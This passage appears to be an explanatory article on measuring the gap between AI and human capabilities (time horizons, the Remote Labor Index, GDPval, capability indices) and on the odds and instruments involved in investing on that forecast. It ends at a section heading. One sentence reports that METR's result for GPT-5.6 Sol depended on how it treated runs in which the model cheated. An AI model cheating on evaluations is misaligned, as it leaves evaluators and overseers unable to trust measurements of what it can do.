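# Forecasting the gap between human and machine capabilities, and investing on the forecast

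## What it means to bet on the gap between people and machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform trained people at some tasks and trail them at others. Some investors and companies bet money that these systems will match people at more tasks and then increasingly outperform them. Such a bet also depends on a forecast about money, so it can lose even if the forecast about technology is right.

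The technology forecast concerns the *capability gap*, the difference between what AI systems and people achieve on the same tasks. Either can be ahead. Researchers usually measure the gap with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They compare the AI system's score with a *human baseline*, the measured or estimated performance of people on those tasks.

### Ahead, level and behind

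How AI compares with people depends heavily on the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects published comparisons from many fields, including results on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. When researchers built GPQA in late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%. About a year later, the best model scored about 88%. But robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, a figure the paper takes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

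Much computer work lies between these cases. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave a range of assignments to Claude Fable 5.2, a model released by the AI company Anthropic in November 2026. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by its plan for a new business if a team of MBA students had handed it in. Mollick also asked for a website that recreated a notoriously demanding literature course from 1941. Mollick estimated that the site would have taken people months to make, and checks found no major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, however, and the model did not detect this problem until Mollick complained.

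The gap is widening, as commentators often say, only where AI is already ahead. If A is the AI system's score and H is the human baseline, the gap is A − H. H stays roughly constant from year to year while A rises, so improvements narrow the gap until A reaches H and widen it after that. On GPQA the gap moved from −26 points to about +23, and it can't exceed +35 because the maximum score is 100%. A test reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers must then look for further widening on harder tests, or in speed and cost.

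Margondai and colleagues reject the general claim that the gap is widening. Their main counterexample is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but professionals routinely sustain much longer work, so on this measure they describe AI as "behind and closing, not ahead and pulling away". The result of a comparison can also depend on the time allowed. On AI research tasks reported in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

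This unevenness complicates forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Current models are superhuman in many respects but lack generality, so on this definition the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. A forecast date for AGI is therefore of little use to an investor trying to predict when AI will surpass people at a particular job.

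### Success, quality, speed and cost

A gap in *success* is a difference in the share of tasks that people and AI systems complete to a required standard. The Remote Labor Index measures success by how often judges rate an AI agent's work on real freelance projects as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported that three newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, scored higher than every model tested before them.

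A gap in *quality* is a difference in how good each piece of work is, and it can look quite different from a gap in success. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them against the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of those standards on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it, so the success rate was effectively zero. Epoch had already removed one basic charting task from the test because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. A follow-up a few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard.

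Claims about speed need checking, because some compare AI systems with each other rather than with people. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with updated software around it, completes tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the company's previous model. OpenAI also says the model can do many time-consuming tasks faster than the user can. That claim is about the gap between people and machines, but OpenAI gives no comparable figure for it.

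*Cost* is the meaning closest to an investor's concerns, and the easiest to understate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. A job that needs a million tokens of reading and 200,000 of writing costs $16. If a professional would charge $200 for the same job, the model looks more than twelve times cheaper. But if someone must also spend $60 worth of time checking each result, and half the results are unusable, the average cost of a usable result is (16 + 60) ÷ 0.5 = $152, and most of the saving is gone. Margondai and colleagues make this objection to a widely repeated claim that models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. The claim includes the cost of running the model but leaves out the work of specifying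 the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

### Four claims behind one bet

An investor who buys a company's shares because AI is improving relies on four claims all being true. The table gives an invented probability for each claim, assuming the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability if the claims above it hold | Probability that all claims so far hold |
|---|---|---|
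| The trend in AI performance continues | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Better performance earns money | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| The chosen company keeps that money | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| The price does not yet reflect it | 0.5 | 0.12 |

This investor is 80% confident about the technology but has only a 12% chance of being right about everything the bet needs. More research into AI progress would help little. Complete certainty that the trend will continue would raise that chance only to 15%, whereas raising the probability of the claim about price from 50% to 75% would raise it to 18%.

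The probabilities have to be conditional because the probability of each claim depends on the others. If the trend is so clear that anyone can extend it, other investors have probably extended it too, so the price is less likely to leave it out. An investor who estimates each claim separately and then multiplies the probabilities will miss this.

Each claim can fail in a different way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that extending a trend assumes continuity, and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

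A new capability can take a long time to make money. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in products and workflows, and when it measurably affects the economy. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. AI may well spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But even if AI is adopted quickly, it may still be unreliable. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a model can be very good on average but hard to use productively, because it may answer one question correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, with equal confidence. Users who cannot tell which answers are correct have to check all of them.

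Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already worth too little to justify the price of Fable 5.2. A stronger model would bring in no more revenue from those tasks unless it were cheaper.

Even when AI creates value, the company an investor has chosen may not keep it, because competition can force the company to pass the gain on to customers. For instance, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 as an improvement on Fable 5.1, with output up to 30% faster, and lowered the price. Whether Anthropic gained as well as its customers depends on how much more they bought and what the model costs to run.

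A gain is *priced in* when the market price of an asset already reflects it. Suppose a share costs $100 because buyers expect the company's profits to triple. If profits triple on schedule, someone who buys at $100 earns roughly the ordinary return for a share that risky, with no extra reward for having been right about AI. If profits only double, the buyer may lose money even though the company is growing quickly.

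The 12% is therefore the chance that the whole argument is correct. The chance of making a profit is different, because the share price may rise for unrelated reasons or because other investors become more enthusiastic about AI.

### When a small chance justifies a stake

An unlikely bet can still be a good one if it pays enough. Suppose the investor loses the whole stake if any of the four claims fails, and receives M times the stake if all four hold. The investor then gets back an average of 0.12 × M dollars per dollar staked, which is a profit when M is above about 8.3. A payoff of ten times the stake returns $1.20 on average, while a payoff of five times returns $0.60.

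The result also depends on how much the investor loses if the argument fails. If the investor recovers half the stake, the average becomes 0.12 × M + 0.88 × 0.5, and any payoff above about 4.7 times the stake makes the bet profitable on average. Shares in an established company often keep some value after a disappointment, so this case may be closer to ordinary investing than a total loss is.

A small error in the estimated probability can change whether such a bet looks worthwhile. If a winning bet returns ten times the stake, it is attractive at a probability of 12% and unattractive at 9%, and few people can forecast a technology that precisely. A favourable average return also does not make it sensible to stake everything. If a losing bet loses the whole stake, an investor who stakes everything on a 12% chance is ruined 88 times in 100.

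### The instruments and who uses them

A *share* is part-ownership of a company, and its price moves with what investors expect the company to earn. A *bond* is a tradable loan. The borrower pays interest and repays the original sum on a set date. In a *short sale*, an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. An *option* gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price up to a set date. *Leverage* is the ratio of a portfolio's market exposure to the investor's own money. A ratio above one means the investor is borrowing or using derivatives, which are contracts, such as options, whose value depends on the price of something else. A *margin call* is a lender's demand for more collateral after assets bought with borrowed money have fallen in value.

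The choice of instrument changes what has to happen for the bet to pay off. A bondholder needs the company to stay solvent, and gains little if its profits soar. An option to buy adds a deadline, because it pays nothing if the price rises only after the option has expired. With leverage, the share price along the way matters as well as the final price. An investor with $100 who borrows another $100 to buy shares has a leverage of two. A 30% fall in the shares costs $60, or 60% of the investor's own money. The lender may then issue a margin call, and an investor who cannot meet it has to sell, even if the shares later recover and the forecast proves correct.

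Several kinds of investor and company make these bets. Funds bet with their clients' money. One is the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which Goldman (2025) describes in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* as built around the theme of AGI. The fund lost 65% in a single quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. AI developers pay for computing power to build models that they have yet to sell. Cloud companies build the data centres, and Sarma and colleagues treat their spending as an implicit forecast, though it may also reflect a fear of falling behind competitors. Lenders finance both developers and cloud companies in return for interest, so they share in the losses if a borrower fails but not in any unexpected profits.

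Ordinary savers take part in this bet through index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index in proportion to the companies' size. *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ten companies make up about 39% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and that the top five, all technology giants, make up 29%. A saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index has $29,000 in those five companies. On 20 November 2026 the index closed 11.6% below the record it had set on 6 October. The chip maker Nvidia then reinstated the chief executive who had resigned weeks earlier. Its shares rose 31% and the index rose 4.7%, which increased the retirement savings of millions of people who had made no forecast about AI.

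## Measuring AI performance against human performance

Measuring a capability gap requires measuring both the AI system and people, and human performance is usually harder to measure. Researchers can run a model on the same task repeatedly at modest expense. For each human attempt, they have to find and pay a suitable professional, who may not finish. Many published comparisons therefore rest on a handful of people or on an estimate of human performance. The human baseline also varies between measures: it may be a length of working time, a piece of paid work or an expert's answer, and some measures have none.

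### Time horizons

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon. A task that takes a skilled person four hours is usually harder than one that takes four minutes, so METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically gets about four human attempts.

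METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for n times is the nth root of their product. If three people finish in 1, 1 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 8, or 2 hours. The ordinary average is 3.3 hours, because the slow worker raises it more. Since METR excludes failures, it records a task as short even if three people fail and only one succeeds quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts lengthens the horizons. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used a time supplied by an expert.

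Each model then attempts every task six times, with software around it that lets it use tools and work in steps. From the results METR fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task in minutes, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. The number a reflects the model's ability, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) = a / b at the 50% time horizon. At 80%, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (a − 1.386) / b.

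GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example because two points are enough to recover its curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. In minutes, log₂(137) is about 7.098 and log₂(25) is about 4.644. The difference is 2.454, so b = 1.386 ÷ 2.454 ≈ 0.565, and a = 0.565 × 7.098 ≈ 4.01. Putting other task lengths into the formula gives these predictions:

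| Human time for the task | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve of success rate against task length falls slowly. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of little over two hours, but it should still complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person a full working day. It should also fail one in three tasks that take a person an hour. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute, but METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

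A second try is also often unlikely to fix a failure, even when a model's estimated chance of success is 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a given task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. A company that pays for five attempts at a task therefore benefits much less from the extra attempts than it would if they were independent.

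The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work without help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A large amount of short work does not count as a long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since a manager could split them among 1,000 people.

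The monetary value of a horizon depends on who was timed. The people METR timed came to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Suppose a task takes such a person two hours but takes the engineer who normally maintains that software 30 minutes. A model that does the task saves the employer 30 minutes of the engineer's time, even though METR counts it as a two-hour task. The horizon is the difficulty at which the model fails half the time, regardless of what share of people would also fail. METR counts all of the model's attempts but only the successful human ones, so a model's horizon is not the point at which it matches people.

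An investor would use this measure to judge how large a self-contained software task a company can hand to a model. The 80% point is the better guide where mistakes are expensive to find. Neither applies directly to other kinds of work. METR has found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

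### Comparing finished work with paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) compares AI agents with freelancers by their finished work, which is what a customer choosing between them cares about. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and animation. Half of them took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and judges assess whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

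In November 2026, about a year after the best agent had scored 2.5%, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, which lets the model use more computing on each project. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same table. A client who gave every project to an agent scoring 41.3% would still be worse off on more than half of them.

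The share of projects an agent completes can also differ from the share of money those projects are worth. If nine projects are worth $100 each and a tenth is worth $5,000, an agent that completes only the nine small ones has a success rate of 90% but has done about 15% of the work by value. To forecast revenue, an investor would want to know which projects the agent completed and what the clients paid for them.

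GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares models' work with human experts' work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own work and produced a finished example of each, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare that example with a model's version, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

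When such a test counts wins and ties together, parity with people is above 50% if graders declare any ties. If two equally good professionals compete and graders declare a tie in 20% of cases, each wins 40% and so wins or ties 60%. A model that wins or ties 50% would therefore be behind. On the Remote Labor Index, the professional whose work sets the standard scores 100% by definition, but a second freelancer given the same brief would probably lose some comparisons. Without that second freelancer's score, nobody can tell how far 41.3% is from ordinary professional performance.

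Scores on GDPval are higher partly because its tasks are shorter and come with the necessary context. Both tests leave out the conversation in which a client works out what they want and asks for changes. They are still the closest substitute an investor has for a customer's decision to buy, if the tasks resemble the work the company sells.

### Expert problems and open problems

Some problems are too specialised for researchers to recruit a panel of people to attempt them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite final answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. If an expert charged $1,000 a day, an invented figure, a full day's work would cost more than 300 times as much as the model's answer, not counting the cost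 of checking it.

However, the model had found errors in several of the experts' solutions, so some answers first marked wrong turned out to be right. A test can't show that a model is better than the people who wrote the answer key unless someone corrects the key. The sample is also small. With 49 successes out of 50, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 89% to nearly 100%.

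These calculations were well defined, but in research someone has to define the problem first. That made a large difference on an earlier set of over 700 science questions, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the open-ended research tasks. Both scores are old by the standards of AI, but an investor in a company that sells research tools should still ask which kind of question a score comes from.

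An open mathematical problem has no human solution to compare an AI's with. In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI reports that one of its internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations that describe fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. No mathematician had solved it, so there is no human completion time to compare with the model's. The number of years a problem has stood open is a poor substitute, because it also depends on how many people worked on it and how hard they tried.

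When a model solves a problem that no person had solved, an investor might use the result to reject the claim that AI systems can only repeat what people already know. But the investor can't calculate a success rate from it, because developers announce the problems their models solve and rarely list all the ones they tried. To estimate how often a customer will get a useful result, the investor needs a test with a list of problems fixed in advance.

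### Scores with no human unit

A benchmark can fail to distinguish between models at the bottom of its scale, just as it does at the top when scores saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one may both score 0%. Models pass quickly through the range between these extremes, so no single test can track their progress for long.

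Their remedy is a *capability index*, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes it as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the results together. Two models need not have taken the same tests. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links them.

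Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, set by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was set by the freezing and boiling points of water. No person has a score, so an investor can't use the index to judge whether AI has overtaken people at anything, but can use it to see which developer leads. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering benchmarks alone, however, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, which may matter more to someone valuing a company that sells coding tools.

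A two-point lead is harder to interpret. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a proper interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement. A degree Celsius is the same step at any temperature, but a point on a benchmark may represent a very large gain in ability or almost none. If Lewis is right, scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, or whether progress is speeding up. The index's formula makes its points consistent with one another under the model's assumptions, but not proportional to usefulness. Hong found that even the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

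*Perplexity* is even further from human work. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the test records the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the correct fragment a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely choices. If the probability rises to one third, perplexity falls to 3.

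On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and revise the limits over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is practical because it takes little compute to calculate and can still show improvement after models have answered every question in an ordinary test correctly.

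Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can make the model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the limit could use it to keep improving its products.

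The objection about gaming also seems strong, because perplexity depends on the text. A developer could train on material that resembles the test, and two companies' figures are comparable only if both use the same text and count fragments the same way. The proposed limits concern how far AI exceeds people, but a perplexity of 3 doesn't correspond to any human job or length of task, so somebody would have to use another test to decide where human ability lies. For an investor, perplexity may be an early sign that a developer's next model will be strong, but it can't show what customers will pay for.

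### Saturation and missing baselines

Saturation makes progress look slower than it is. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI records 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. That 52-point rise in two years left only 13 points to gain, so a chart of the scores has to flatten. Someone who sees only the chart may conclude that AI has stopped improving.

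AI models are also approaching the maximum score on harder tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings. Both scores leave little room to measure further improvement.

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR can measure it only with tasks long enough for the model to fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, raised the total from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times and the rest had estimates, so human evidence was weakest for the long tasks that mattered most in measuring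 the newest models.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide and lopsided because a strong model passes nearly every task, so the estimate of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a few long tasks. Passing one or two more of them would move the estimate by many hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

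Revising the tasks can also change the measured horizon of the same model. When METR revised its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals. Still, anyone who compares an old figure for one model with a new figure for another will mistake part of the revision's effect for progress. METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated.

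Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recalls that many academics found GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocking in 2024, and argues that each new generation of tests costs more. At an assumed $100 an hour, four attempts at a 40-hour task cost $16,000. Thirty such tasks cost $480,000, excluding the cost of writing them, and some of the attempts will fail and yield no completion time.

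Even if the human times were accurate, the scale would have a problem, because METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relation between time and difficulty from the data. They found that difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do the 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing the 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 to 30 minutes, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

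The two statisticians tested this by dividing the tasks into five groups, fitting their curves on four and predicting results on the fifth, and repeating this for each group. Their predictions beat those of a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the correction mainly affects models that investors no longer care about. The statisticians do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their own ability scores on METR's scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

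The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, and no data show how difficulty rises beyond that length. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be about equally hard for a model, a small improvement could extend its time horizon from a week to a month, but if difficulty rises steeply over that range, a large improvement could barely extend it.

### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) describes METR's attempt to overcome these limits. The researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the older suite, and tasks that are more open-ended, concentrating on abilities that could speed up AI research itself.

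The time horizon kept growing on work that a program can score. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is many times GPT-5's figure from the previous year, though the tasks differ. The new suite extends the scale to longer tasks, but the human times are still its weakest part because most of them are estimates. If the estimators typically put a 20-hour task at 40 hours, a reported horizon of a week is actually half a week.

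The update also distinguishes *verifiable tasks* from *judgement tasks*. A verifiable task has a result that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. Only experts or the passage of time can assess the result of a judgement task, such as the choice of a research direction. Developers can readily use reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks because an automatic check supplies the reward. On judgement tasks, the reward is slow to arrive or hard to define, which is a reason to expect slower progress.

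In one of METR's judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models can evidently pass that bar without producing a design that METR would use.

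In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used similar material, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). Another of the five was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The training task is easy to score because training time and the model's accuracy can be measured. Arguments are scored against other people's opinions, so a model that disagrees with the raters loses marks even if it is right.

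These results deserve less weight than the horizons, whether they count for or against AI. There are few judgement tasks, and the staff of one organisation judged the evaluation designs by their own needs. Many designs by competent people might also fail to interest them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on judgement tasks to remain difficult to establish. An investor whose forecast requires AI to take over research, and not only the programming within it, is relying on the ability that has been measured least.

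Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work assigned by its employees than on the verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, and OpenAI's success charts left out uncertain outcomes. These assisted successes differ from METR's, in which the agent works alone. OpenAI also says that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for each workday of human labour, but that figure doesn't measure the value of the agents' output.

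Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to argue that horizons from benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares the length of task that models complete at an 80% success rate inside each company to the length that benchmark scores imply for the same models. At Google, the implied length is roughly six hours, 41 times as long as the internal figure of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, it is 33 times as long as the internal figure.

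Part of the gap between a working week and nine minutes comes from the level of reliability. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for newer models, a 40-hour horizon at 50% becomes about seven hours at 80%, which is still nearly 50 times nine minutes. Real assignments are messier than test tasks and depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down, which would explain some of the remaining gap. Naam also lists the objection that some of the assignments may have been impossible. Employees try things that nobody could do, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. To tell whether the model was weak or the request was impossible, the companies would have to give people a sample of the same assignments and publish how often they succeeded.

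## Fitting a trend and extending it

A time horizon describes one model. To predict later models, a forecaster needs several horizons with their dates, a line fitted through them and a reason to expect the line to continue. The arithmetic is simple. Forecasts differ mainly because forecasters choose different years, models and curves.

### From dated horizons to a doubling time

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Forecasters therefore fit a line to the logarithm of the horizon:

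log₂(h) = c + g · t

Here h is the horizon in minutes, t is the model's release date in months, c is the height of the line at t = 0, and g is its slope. An increase of 1 in log₂(h) is one doubling, so g is the number of doublings per month and the doubling time is d = 1/g months. The usual way to choose the line is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope is then

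g = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where y is log₂(h), a bar marks an average, and Σ means the sum over all the models.

Four models from 2025 are enough to show the calculation. The horizons are the estimates that METR published in January 2026.

| Model | Months after February 2025 | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 2 | 121 | 6.92 |
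| GPT-5 | 6 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 320 | 8.32 |

The average date is 4.25 months and the average logarithm is 7.22. The top of the fraction comes to 12.40 and the bottom to 48.75, so g is about 0.254 and the doubling time is 3.9 months. But four points are too few to rely on. Leaving out just Claude 3.7 Sonnet lengthens the doubling time to 5.0 months.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year. That factor is 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months, 8 for 4 months, and about 10 for 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so going from 7 months to 3.6 roughly triples the factor rather than doubling it.

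### The projection to December 2027

To project a horizon m months ahead, the forecaster multiplies the starting value by 2^(m/d), where d is the doubling time in months. The starting point here is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR (2026) puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. For a projection to December 2027, m is 22.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 22 months | Horizon in December 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
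|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.1 | about 106 hours | 2.7 |
| 4 months | 5.5 | about 540 hours | 14 |
| 3.6 months | 6.1 | about 830 hours | 21 |

The slowest of these trends ends with models that succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person under three weeks, and the fastest ends with tasks that take a person nearly five months. The choice of trend matters much less over a shorter period. For August 2026, six months after the start, a doubling time of 7 months gives a task length of 22 hours, and a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 38 hours.

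An error in the starting value carries through in proportion. When METR counted only its unpublished tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. With a doubling time of 4 months, that start leads to about 325 hours instead of 540, which sets the forecast back by three months. A forecaster can also start from the fitted line instead of the latest model. The line through the four 2025 models reaches 9.8 hours in February 2026, so Opus 4.6 was above it, and a projection that starts at 12 hours assumes that later models will stay above it too. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12 hours includes the correction, but the 2025 figures do not.)

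The 80% horizon leads to much shorter projections. For Opus 4.6 it was little more than an hour. METR finds very similar trends at both levels of reliability, so the same three doubling times apply. Starting from one hour, they give about 9, 45 and 69 hours in December 2027. An investor who hears that AI will soon do "five-month tasks" also needs to know how often it will succeed.

All of these projections go far beyond METR's longest tasks for Opus 4.6, which take a person about 30 hours. The 3.6-month trend passes that length by the middle of 2026 and the 7-month trend in November. Beyond that point, each projection assumes that developers will find every doubling of task length about as hard to achieve as earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption failed even for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

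### Which years to include

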